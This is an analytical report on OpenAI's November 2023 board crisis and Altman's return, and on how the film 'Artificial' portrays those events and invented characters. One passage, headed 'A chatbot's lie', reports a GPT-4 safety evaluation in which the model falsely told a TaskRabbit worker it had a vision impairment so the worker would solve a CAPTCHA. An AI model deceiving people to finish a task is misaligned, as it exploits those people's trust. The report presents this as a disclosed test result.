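OpenAI's employees learned of the dismissal when the public did. As far as Brockman knew, the management team, apart from Murati, found out shortly after OpenAI published the announcement. Sutskever spoke to staff at a company meeting that afternoon, and the technology news site The Information reported some of what he said.

One employee asked whether the dismissal was a coup or a hostile takeover. Sutskever said he understood the choice of word but disagreed with it, because "this was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit." Another asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern the most important company in the world, and he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it."

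Sutskever's first answer described the law correctly, but it probably persuaded few people in the room, since he was asking them to accept that the board had done its duty without telling them what Altman had done. His second answer was honest and conceded a good deal. To defend a secret process, he needed to explain why it had to be secret, and he could hardly tell Altman's employees that the board had expected Altman to sabotage it.

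Murati tried to reassure staff. Reuters reported that she told them the relationship with Microsoft was stable and that its executives, including Nadella, had "utmost confidence" in OpenAI. She could not vouch for the dismissal itself, because the directors had not told her their reasons either.

Many employees also had money at stake. A pending tender offer was to let them sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it was suddenly unclear whether the sale would go ahead. Their loyalty to Altman could still be sincere, but the directors were asking for employees' trust on a matter that might cost some of them a lot of money.

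### The first resignations

According to The Information, three senior researchers told colleagues that night that they had resigned. They were Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Sutskever's side could have discounted Pachocki's departure because he was Sutskever's younger rival.

Mądry's departure is harder to discount. He was on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead OpenAI's preparedness team, which studied whether its models could cause catastrophes. If the dismissal had simply been a dispute over whether to put safety ahead of products, he should have sided with the board. Instead he left within hours, although this shows only that he objected to the dismissal or to the way the board carried it out.

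Three resignations were not many in a company of about 770, and most employees were still waiting for an explanation. The senior executives were waiting for one too, and they confronted the directors in a call that evening. According to *The New York Times*, Jason Kwon told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

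Toner's statement was defensible in principle, since a director who thought the company was endangering the nonprofit's mission could not put the company's survival first. But the executives were bound to hear it as a threat, because their careers depended on the company and they still had not heard any example of what Altman had done. They insisted that the directors resign that night, and the directors refused.

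### How much of this followed from secrecy

In its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI mentioned both the board's haste and the lack of "advance notice to key stakeholders". Each made the other worse. By consulting fewer people, the directors had fewer chances to hear that a vague accusation would not satisfy the staff, or that Brockman would not stay.

Secrecy does not explain everything that went wrong, because a board can dismiss someone by surprise and still publish its reasons afterwards. The directors kept silent on Friday afternoon partly on legal advice, and partly because the best examples would have exposed Murati. A defender of the board could fairly say that any detailed charge would have invited a lawsuit from Altman and a public argument over each item. But the public argument happened anyway, and the directors had to conduct it without presenting their evidence. They might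 have done better to give one example that did not depend on Murati, such as the false report about GPT-4's safety approvals, which Toner had checked herself.

### The day on screen

Most of the film's version of these hours is still unknown, so it cannot yet be compared with the record. No description has surfaced of who speaks on the call, where Garfield's Altman is when he takes it, how long it lasts or how Cooper Hoffman's Brockman reacts. There is also no description of how the film treats the warning to Microsoft, the staff meeting or the resignations.

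We can safely label the film's treatment of the five-day crisis "compressed", although we can't tell from this which parts of the Friday it keeps. Bautista writes of a "climactic ouster weekend", which places the crisis near the end of a film that has already covered two decades. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, wanted more of the events of 2023 but thought the film was already long enough.

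The trailers add little. Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* lists scenes of company dinners, private jets, beach parties and drives around San Francisco. One of the jets could be taking Altman to or from Las Vegas, but it could as easily be going elsewhere. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield makes Sam Altman almost charming in full Artificial trailer* covers Altman's charm, the bunker and his nonchalance about the technology.

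Esquire Singapore's writer also calls Sutskever the man who "fired Altman." That is right in the narrow sense that Sutskever spoke the words. Morris (2025) more carefully describes an effort that Sutskever led.

The real call would be difficult to film as a climax. It was a video call between five people that lasted a few minutes, in which one of them delivered a short message and Altman offered to help. Cheshire's review mentions a "climactic showdown" with Sutskever and the board. If that means a boardroom confrontation on the Friday, Rich invented it, because Altman was in another state. It may instead refer to the talks at OpenAI's office on the Sunday, when Altman was in the building. A scene at the racetrack would also be inaccurate, though understandable, because many accounts place him there.

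Sutskever's text message on the Thursday night is a more interesting problem for the script because the film's Sutskever, according to Wales and other critics, is unable to lie. The real one asked Altman for a conversation without mentioning that three other directors would be there or that they had already voted to dismiss him. This deceived Altman, though it was not quite a lie. Rich could make good drama out of an honest man forcing himself to send that message. If someone else sets up the call in the film, or if Sutskever warns Altman of what is coming, the film will make its hero look better by leaving out one of the less attractive things he did.

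Bautista's account of an earlier scene suggests how the film may treat the staff. At a company retreat, Sutskever burns an effigy, hoping to turn OpenAI towards AI that helps humanity, but chants of "Feel the AGI" drown him out. According to the record, the real Sutskever also burned an effigy, but he led the chant himself. By the time of the dismissal, an audience will probably expect the employees to side with Altman. The real Sutskever did not expect this, which partly explains why the directors had prepared so badly.

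Gohil finds comedy in how these influential people behave when someone challenges their authority, and says that Garfield's Altman stays remarkably confident while the company is in trouble. That approach could suit the dismissal scene well. Altman's question, "How can I help?", is already close to a joke, and an actor could play it as shock, good manners or the start of a counterattack, though the record doesn't establish which it was.

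Brockman may suffer most from the compression. Gohil praises Hoffman's performance, but Wales left the film with no idea what Brockman did at OpenAI. Bautista mentions an amusing scene in which somebody plays the video game Dota in his underwear. The real Brockman led the project whose software beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, so the scene may show part of his work, but Bautista doesn't name the player.

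If other viewers are as puzzled as Wales, they will find it hard to see why Brockman's resignation mattered. Brockman had built OpenAI's engineering from the beginning, and the directors had counted on him to help keep the company together. Viewers who know him only as Altman's friend will see his resignation as an act of friendship, and may miss that the board's plan for the handover had failed by shortly after four on the first afternoon.

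## How Altman returned

OpenAI's directors refused to resign on Friday night, and nobody had the legal power to make them. But four days later the board took Altman back. By then his friends, the investors, Microsoft and almost all the staff were pressing for his return, and each group made the others' threats more believable.

### The campaign from Altman's house

Altman flew home from Las Vegas to San Francisco and organised his return to OpenAI from his house. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that former employees and a team of lawyers helped him. So did Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant who had handled scandals for Bill Clinton's White House. Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist damaging information about the board.

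On Saturday Altman posted "i love the openai team so much", and many employees reposted it with a heart. Two days before the staff published their letter, everyone, including the directors, could already see how much support he had. When he came to the office for talks on Sunday, he posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge and wrote that it was the first and last time he would wear one.

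The directors had decided not to give examples of what Altman had done, so reporters heard mostly from people who wanted him back. On Saturday, for instance, *The Verge* reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign but had missed a 5 pm deadline, after which many employees were ready to quit. Its source was someone close to Altman. The directors probably had discussed resigning, since they kept negotiating about it for days. But a report that they had already given in made it harder for them to hold out.

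Publicity alone can't explain the reversal. Lehane and Chesky could use the staff's affection for Altman, but they could hardly have created it in a day. They also couldn't offer 770 people new jobs or buy their shares.

### The investors and the share sale

Several investment firms, including Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, wanted Altman back. Reuters reported that some investors were studying whether they could sue the board. Their case would have been weak, because OpenAI had warned them in writing that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that its duty to its mission came before their profits.

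Besides a lawsuit, Thrive could bargain with the pending tender offer for employees' shares, which it was leading. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so a sale like this was the employees' main chance to sell them. According to the *New Yorker*, Thrive put the purchase on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The Information reported that a second sale, for early investors, was also in doubt.

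Thrive had a business reason to hesitate, since few investors would pay the old price for a company that had just lost its chief executive and might lose its staff. But its decision gave every employee who had hoped to sell shares a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after he returned, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2024 that the sale was complete.

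### The weekend talks

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's headquarters, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft mediated. Altman insisted that every director who had voted against him resign. Bloomberg reported that he would return only if the board also cleared him of wrongdoing.

The second demand was probably harder for the directors to accept. They could resign without changing their minds about Altman, but clearing him would have meant withdrawing a charge they had published two days earlier and still believed.

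The two sides also disagreed about who should replace the directors. Investors had drawn up a list that reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Other reported candidates were Laurene Powell Jobs, the businesswoman and widow of Steve Jobs, and Chesky, who was helping run Altman's campaign that weekend. Microsoft also wanted a board seat. The directors had dismissed Altman partly because they could not supervise him, so they had good reason to resist a board made up of his friends.

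### The approach to Anthropic

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival run by Dario and Daniela Amodei. News organisations reported during the crisis that the board had asked Dario Amodei about this and about replacing Altman, and that he had declined. Sutskever described the episode under oath two years later.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Toner told the other directors on the Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with both Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

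When the deposition became public, news reports such as Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* covered Anthropic's excitement. That excitement doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier reports that Amodei declined, since he could have liked the idea on the call and turned it down after considering the obstacles. Sutskever didn't know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they were the two companies' complicated agreements with investors, which is plausible because Microsoft had backed OpenAI, while Google and Amazon had backed Anthropic.

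Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive. Toner denied this in a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, writing that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with his recollection of the others' support.

Toner's first denial is consistent with his testimony, because he said he didn't know who made the first approach. Her second denial contradicts it. Unlike her, he was under oath, but he was describing what other people seemed to think during a chaotic weekend. He strongly opposed the merger and may have mistaken their willingness to listen for support.

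OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be hinting at a conflict of interest. She had Sutskever confirm that Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with Open Philanthropy, where Toner once worked. These connections are real, but they don't show that Toner acted for Anthropic. The directors also had a simpler reason to consider a merger, because they urgently needed someone to run OpenAI and the Amodeis had worked there for years. OpenAI had even promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project was close to AGI and shared OpenAI's concern for safety. Neither company was that close in 2023, but the promise shows that a merger with a rival was less strange for this nonprofit than for most companies.

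### Emmett Shear

The directors also looked for a new chief executive. Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI reportedly turned them down. Late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear in place of Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman back.

Shear had run a large technology company and took the dangers of AI seriously. In September he had written that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should slow down to 1 or 2. This view may have appealed to the directors, but it was bound to worry employees who suspected the board of wanting to hold the company back. According to *The Verge*, staff refused to attend a meeting with him that night. Dozens announced they were resigning, following the three senior researchers who had left on Friday.

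Shear promised to hire an independent investigator and to report within 30 days on how the crisis had come about. He soon became a go-between rather than Altman's rival, and when the two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday, well before the report was due, he wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

### Microsoft's offer

Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Altman reposted the announcement with the words "the mission continues".

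Nadella's offer made a mass resignation more practical. Before it, employees who left would have had to look for work separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company, and they would have lacked computers powerful enough to continue their research. Microsoft could provide the jobs, money and computers at once. It already ran OpenAI's systems and had broad rights to use its technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared.

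Microsoft could also have hurt OpenAI by slowing the flow of money and computing time. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which took the form of computing time. Microsoft's executives had three plans, according to Charles Duhigg's December 2023 article in the *New Yorker*. The first was to support Murati and see whether the board would change its mind. If that failed, they would use the unpaid money as leverage to bring Altman back and replace the directors. The third was to hire Altman and his colleagues.

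It isn't clear how much Altman wanted the Microsoft job. *The Verge* reported on Monday that his move was not final and that he and Brockman would still return to OpenAI if the directors stepped aside. After the settlement, Altman wrote that on Sunday evening joining Microsoft had seemed the best path for him and the team. He may well have intended to join on Sunday and found by Monday that the offer was more useful for putting pressure on the board.

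In interviews on Monday, Nadella said he would work with Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft, but that OpenAI's governance had to change. Microsoft's shares closed at a record high that day.

### The employees' letter

OpenAI's staff published their letter to the board on Monday morning with about 500 signatures. About 745 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) eventually signed. They wrote that the directors' conduct showed they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and complained that the board had never given written evidence for its accusations. They also quoted the remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

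The signatories demanded that all the directors resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had a job for everyone. Because of the word "may", signing did not commit anyone to leaving, so the number of signatures overstates how many people would have gone.

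We can learn little from the number of signatures about why people signed, because those who did so out of loyalty, for money or to save the company all appear on the same list. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that some employees were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or their work, or didn't want to lose their jobs. She also said that employees had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return without accountability or the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid he would retaliate if they didn't support him. Her explanation is fairly generous, given that she was one of the people the letter attacked.

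Some employees were truly loyal to Altman. Three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Altman had also led the company through the most successful year in its history.

An employee who cared only about money had reason to sign only if the threat was likely to work. If 745 people had really moved to Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value, and nobody would have bought them at the old price. By Monday afternoon, hundreds had signed, and the threat was likely to work. Each new signature made signing safer for the next person and made those who hadn't signed easier to notice. *Business Insider* reported in December 2023 that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft at all, and that some had felt pressure to sign.

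The best evidence that people signed because they feared OpenAI would collapse comes from Murati and Sutskever, whose opinions of Altman are on record. Murati, whose name was first on the list, had given Sutskever, whose name was twelfth, much of the material for his memo. Neither can have signed simply out of devotion to Altman, and Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares in OpenAI.

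The most widely shared reasons for signing the letter were probably fear that OpenAI would collapse and anger at the directors for putting it at risk, since even people who distrusted Altman could feel both. Signers who owned shares also feared losing money. Loyalty to Altman may have mattered most among those who organised the letter and persuaded others to sign.

### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not be coming back and that Shear would take over, The Information reported. Early on Monday, Sutskever wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman replied with three hearts.

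In his apology, Sutskever expressed regret for what he had done but did not say he had been wrong about Altman. *WIRED* reported that in his testimony at the 2026 trial, he stood by his role in the dismissal. The simplest explanation is that he regretted the damage to OpenAI more than his opinion of Altman.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sutskever changed his mind after long discussions with employees and an emotional conversation at the office with Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, who cried and pleaded with him. His testimony suggests another reason, though the conversation may well have moved him too. The executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had thought its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be,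 but that at that point the answer was "definitely 'No' for me".

TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025), a short summary on a website about a technology talk show, is a weaker source. It says Sutskever supported Altman's return because he pragmatically accepted that Altman was the person most likely to survive and lead. This resembles his remark in the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be good at wielding power. But he introduced that remark with "right now", so it described his views in October 2025, not his reasons two years earlier. TBPN Digest also describes a "year-long plot" with Murati, which his testimony does not support. Its account of his motive therefore deserves little weight.

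Sutskever remained an employee after the settlement but had no clear role. When Altman formally returned on 29 November, he wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how he could continue his work. On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He praised the company and said he was confident that it would build safe AGI under its current leaders. His younger rival, Jakub Pachocki, replaced him as chief scientist.

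Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had nearly stayed at OpenAI. After he resigned, Murati and Brockman visited him at home, brought letters from colleagues and told him that OpenAI might collapse without him. According to the newspaper, he was willing to return until Brockman called to withdraw the offer because the executives could not work out what his role would be.

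If that report is right, the new vision was not his only reason for leaving. By his deposition in October 2025, he had not spoken to Altman for about a year, or to Brockman for slightly longer.

### The settlement

Even without Sutskever, the three independent directors had enough votes to refuse Altman's return. But holding out might leave them in control of a nonprofit whose company had no staff, while Altman and his colleagues did the same work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them. For directors who cared about safety, that was arguably the worst outcome available.

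D'Angelo did much of the negotiating with Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle.

| Person | Before the dismissal | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and president | President, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | Left the board, role at OpenAI undecided |
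| Helen Toner | Director | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Remained a director |
| Bret Taylor | Not involved | Chairman |
| Larry Summers | Not involved | Director |

Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had no obvious connection to Altman. The new board was to be temporary and would choose further directors. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which became the WilmerHale review.

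Altman got most of what he wanted. He had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board. But he had demanded that all four leave, and D'Angelo stayed. He also did not get the public statement clearing him, or a board of his own allies. The directors who left could reasonably hope that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would supervise him with more authority than they had managed.

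Most of those concessions did not last. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended, and OpenAI added three more directors at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former top lawyer at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat on the board but gave it up in July 2024.

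### The return on screen

Critics describe the return in *Artificial* mostly as Altman's own achievement. Cheshire writes that his "personal power becomes increasingly crucial," especially in the showdown with Sutskever and the board. The cult that Adams describes would make the employees' revolt look like devotion. The A.V. Club interprets the film's recurring bright sunlight as an attempt to expose the "backroom deals and emotional coaxing" of the technology business. Those deals could give Microsoft and the investors a part in the return.

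Nadella is the only main outsider in the real negotiations whom critics have mentioned. Bautista names him but doesn't say who plays him or what he does. No one has yet reported that Shear, Chesky or Lehane appears, or that the film includes D'Angelo's negotiations. It is also unknown whether anyone on screen mentions the share sale, Thrive or the merger proposal. Dario Amodei is a character, but Yorke mentions only that he joins OpenAI from Google. The label for all of these is "cannot yet be told".

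The employees' revolt is more likely to appear in the film. DeFrank mentioned it in August, though in an advance notice, not a review. Gohil says much of the drama comes from conversations and shifting loyalties, and finds the tension well built later in the film. Those descriptions could fit either the weekend of the crisis or the months before it.

Altman's charm partly explains his return. Nadella, the investors and the staff all chose to support him, and few chief executives could have persuaded so many people so quickly. But his charm would have achieved much less without Microsoft's jobs and computers, and the share sale gave even people unmoved by it a reason to want him back. If Rich attributes the return to Altman's persuasiveness alone, the film simplifies the events and makes Altman seem more powerful than he was.

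Rich could have known about the other pressures, because newspapers reported the letter, Microsoft's offer and the share sale put at risk by the crisis while it was happening. He had a better reason for leaving out the call with Anthropic, since Sutskever's account of it became public only after filming. Money is also hard to dramatise in a story about friendship and fear, but one employee worrying about a mortgage would be enough to show what the share sale meant.

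Sutskever's apology could be one of the film's best scenes, and it would show how closely Rich followed the record. In the film, Sutskever, played by Borisov, is unable to lie. The real Sutskever's apology didn't require him to lie, because he said he regretted his part in the board's actions but didn't say that Altman was honest. If the film's Sutskever instead begs forgiveness for misjudging a friend, Rich has invented a change of mind for which there is no evidence.

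### Where the film ends

Nobody has described the last scene. Cheshire says the film makes no predictions about AI, so it probably doesn't jump far into the future. Yorke mentions a "bitter end" and calls Altman and Sutskever "doomed allies", which suggests the two do not make up. Neither critic gives a date for the ending. The film could stop on the night of the settlement or continue to Sutskever's resignation six months later, and it could use captions to explain what happened next.

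Garfield, at least, thinks of Altman as the winner. At a screening that Strange attended, Garfield said he had been looking for a role as a leader who won, after playing the losing Facebook co-founder, Eduardo Saverin, in *The Social Network*. If the film ended on 21 November with Altman triumphant, it would match the outcome as most people understood it that night. It would be more accurate if it also mentioned that Altman had lost his board seat and was about to be investigated.

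An ending in May 2024 would suit a film about Sutskever better. By then Altman was back on the board, and Sutskever was leaving the company he had helped found. He had tried to save it twice, first by dismissing Altman and then by helping to bring him back.

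## People and scenes brought in from outside the crisis

Critics write far more about Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton than about Toner, D'Angelo or Shear, although neither Musk nor Hinton took part in the board's decision or its reversal. *Artificial* also has a bunker, wild parties, a Google executive called John and a pessimist called Zeke. Rich took some of this from other years of OpenAI's history and seems to have made up the rest. Much of it is harmless on its own, but it can change what the crisis appears to be about.

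### Musk as a comic rival

According to Strange, Ike Barinholtz's Musk shadows OpenAI's every move towards success and gets more flustered as the film goes on. The real Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that this would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, but in 2024 it said that Musk had wanted majority ownership and control, or a merger with Tesla, and that the other founders had refused. Bautista reports that the film's Altman explains the exit about as blandly as OpenAI did in 2018, saying it lets everyone do what they are most comfortable with.

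Musk's departure mattered to the later crisis because it affected OpenAI's funding. He had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give towards a $1 billion pledge, but OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from him. A year after he left, OpenAI created a subsidiary to take investors' money, and a few months later Microsoft put in $1 billion. Bautista's summary of the film also goes from Musk's exit to the courting of Microsoft. If Rich connects the two, he has identified Musk's most important, though indirect, contribution to the events of 2023.

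The film left some critics with a less accurate idea of Musk's role. Yorke calls him Altman's "insatiable patron", while Bogen treats both as power-hungry men pursuing profit. Musk and Altman were allies in 2015, but by 2023 they were competitors who insulted each other in public. About a week before the dismissal, Altman joked on X that Musk's new chatbot, Grok, had "cringey boomer humor", and Musk replied with an insult that Grok had written.

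During the crisis Musk took Sutskever's side, writing on X that Sutskever had a good moral compass and would not have done something so drastic unless he thought it necessary. Musk also wanted the public to hear the board's reasons. On 21 November he shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from former OpenAI employees, that accused Altman of deceit and manipulation.

No public evidence shows that Musk did more than this. He had no vote, and Shivon Zilis, who worked for him, had left the board eight months earlier. At a *New York Times* conference on 29 November, he said he had asked a lot of people why the board dismissed Altman and had found nobody who knew. He stood to gain from trouble at a competitor, but that doesn't show he caused it. His posts came after the vote, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

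In one of the film's funniest scenes, Strange reports, Musk realises that OpenAI is taking off without him and whines to an underling on his private jet, "When will Grok be ready??" Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and it released Grok to a small group of testers on 4 November, 13 days before Altman's dismissal. The line therefore fits a scene set between that summer and early November. It would be too early in a scene about ChatGPT's first success the previous winter, when xAI did not exist. Musk was still calling his planned chatbot TruthGPT in April 2023. During the five-day crisis, the line would be slightly late, although most of the public still couldn't use Grok.

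The joke could make Musk look like OpenAI's main competitor, which is a more serious problem than its date. Grok was the first product of a company a few months old, and OpenAI's leaders had more reason to watch Google and Anthropic. Hao and Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic was working on its own chatbot. A viewer who remembers only Musk chasing Altman will miss that Altman was also racing competitors, which worried some of the directors.

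Critics disagree about whether this Musk is a parody. Ruimy (2026) had heard in June that the film made him a villain. ScreenAnarchy finds the character jarring and says the script goes "full SNL" here. Strange says the performance never becomes parody and calls nearly everything about it except the looks and accent "devastatingly accurate". But Strange is comparing Barinholtz with Musk's interviews and stage appearances, so the performance may be accurate only to his public image.

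Musk could be just as absurd in private. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that when he told OpenAI's staff he was leaving, a young researcher questioned his plans and Musk called him a jackass.

### Hinton as the voice of caution

Mark Rylance's Hinton is cautious from early on. The A.V. Club writes that he restrains Sutskever's ambition because he first wants to know that such powerful technology is safe, and that Guadagnino and Rich emphasise that sceptics like him have a point. Strange calls Hinton the "human canary in the coal mine". Bautista says the two scientists set out to build something like Pinocchio, a puppet that could become a real boy by being honest, good and useful.

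The real Hinton became this cautious much later. In November 2015, a month before Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, the *New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. When asked why he continued his research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Adams says that the film's Hinton also thinks AGI is decades away, which matches the record. The Pinocchio plan has no known counterpart. Its three rules resemble both "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula that Anthropic researchers published in 2021, and the Blue Fairy's demand in the Disney film that Pinocchio be brave, truthful and unselfish. Rich may have combined the two.

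The film's Hinton refuses Baidu's richer offer because he fears weapons. This fits the real Hinton's politics, since he moved from the United States to Canada in 1987 partly to avoid depending on military money, but it probably wasn't his reason for the choice. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, Hinton stopped the auction while Baidu was still interested because he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting the highest price.

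Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he said that Google had acted responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told *MIT Technology Review* that new language models, especially GPT-4, had convinced him that machines were on course to become much smarter than he had expected.

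GPT-4, which alarmed Hinton in 2023, came from OpenAI, where his former student Sutskever was chief scientist. Sutskever had been writing about the dangers since at least 2016, so he didn't need Hinton's change of mind to become worried. If the film shows Sutskever finally accepting what Hinton had told him all along, it gets this largely backwards.

Hinton made his best-known comment on the crisis almost a year later, on 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He told reporters he was particularly proud that "one of my students fired Sam Altman," and said Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profit.

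Hinton's remark is so close to the film's plot that Rich may have had it in mind. It is weak evidence about the board's reasons, because Hinton wasn't there and the directors who voted talk mainly about honesty. He also gives Sutskever sole credit for something four directors did. Still, the remark shows that a well-informed person who knew Sutskever could see the dismissal much as the film portrays it.

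### A chatbot's lie

Bautista describes another scene that seems to come from the months before the crisis. The team finds evidence that ChatGPT has lied to complete a task, and Sutskever wants to warn the public. His colleagues fear a panic, but no panic follows.

Rich probably took this from a real test of GPT-4. Researchers from the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, were checking whether the model could act on its own in dangerous ways. At one point it needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker it contacted through the odd-job site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment.

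OpenAI described the test in the documents it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. If that is the film's source, Rich has turned a company disclosure into a brave act by Sutskever in defiance of his colleagues. No such quarrel has come to light. The change prepares the audience to see the dismissal in November as the next step in Sutskever's campaign to warn the world about the product.

### John and Zeke

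Yorke describes John, played by Chris O'Dowd, as a top Google executive who can't see how the company could make money from AI, and who thwarts Hinton and Sutskever. The name suggests John Giannandrea, who worked on machine learning at Google and took charge of its search and AI divisions in early 2016, just after Sutskever left. But Giannandrea's job was to put AI into Google's products, which seems unlike the character, and no one involved in the film has linked the two.

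John's opinion would also have been odd for anyone at the top of Google. By 2012 the company was using neural networks to recognise speech on Android phones, and in 2014 it reportedly paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the AI laboratory DeepMind. Google did hesitate later, withholding its chatbot LaMDA from the general public partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged its reputation. John may be a composite who expresses that hesitation several years early. He is more likely a composite or an invention than a portrait of a real person, but his label remains "cannot yet be told" until the filmmakers or the credits identify him.

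John's purpose in the story is to obstruct Sutskever at Google, so that Altman becomes the one powerful person who takes Sutskever seriously. The real Sutskever had a generous employer that fought to keep him, so his decision to leave was much freer.

Jason Schwartzman's Zeke, the disillusioned PhD, is almost certainly invented. Even the trade press seems puzzled by him. Writing in *Trailer* in late November, Kornits (2026) listed the main characters as Altman, Musk and "whoever Zeke is". Real researchers share his fear of what governments and companies might do with AI, but his other idea, that machines might keep people as a source of energy, sounds more like *The Matrix*. Zeke is useful to the film because he can tell Sutskever early and plainly what might go wrong, but he also makes Sutskever look slower to worry than he was.

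### The bunker

Altman's bunker first appeared in the teaser of 8 September. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* describes him arriving at an isolated compound in a car that "may as well be the Batmobile". He then enters a basement with weapons behind glass, according to Tech Times UK's *Sam Altman's AI Doomsday Fears Come to Life in 'Artificial'* (2026). Adams, who saw the finished film, says the bunker is full of muscular young men.

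The underground shelter in the trailer goes back to Altman's 2016 remark to the *New Yorker* about guns and gas masks. Tech Times UK gives a fuller list of his supplies, which includes gold, antibiotics and potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid after a nuclear accident. Altman didn't list an underground shelter, and Tech Times UK found no evidence that he owns the one in the trailer.

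But he has since come closer to describing one. In July 2025, about a week before shooting began, he told the comedian Theo Von on a podcast that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker, though Von thought they sounded like one.

| | What Altman has said | What the film or teaser shows |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Land in Big Sur that he could fly to, and reinforced basements | An isolated compound with a cellar |
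| Supplies | Guns, gold, medicines, batteries, water and gas masks | Guns and other weapons behind glass |
| Company | Nothing about sharing a shelter with a crowd | Muscular young men |
| Danger | An engineered virus, hostile AI or nuclear war | A disaster that his own technology might cause, as the teaser implies |

The film therefore exaggerates the room fairly mildly. It makes a bigger change to what Altman fears. In 2016 his first example was a virus made in a laboratory, followed by AI. The teaser shows the cellar alongside talk of ChatGPT and a "Pandora's box", so viewers will assume that Altman is hiding from his own invention.

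That makes him look like a hypocrite who sells the public something he secretly expects to be a catastrophe. Altman did take the danger seriously, but he said so openly. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Sutskever signed it too, which fits poorly with a story that sets frightened scientists against Altman. No board member has cited his survival plans as a reason for dismissing him.

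### The parties

Besides the campfires and keggers, Adams describes slow-motion parties in tight white underpants. The campfires at least recall the real burning of the effigy. OpenAI also used a social occasion to recruit its first researchers. *WIRED* reported that in 2015 Brockman took the people he wanted to hire to a Napa Valley winery for a day.

The underwear parties have no known counterpart, so this report labels them "invented". Bautista's scene of Altman microwaving pizza in a house full of start-up founders is too ordinary to check, but young founders do live like that, and Altman was once one of them.

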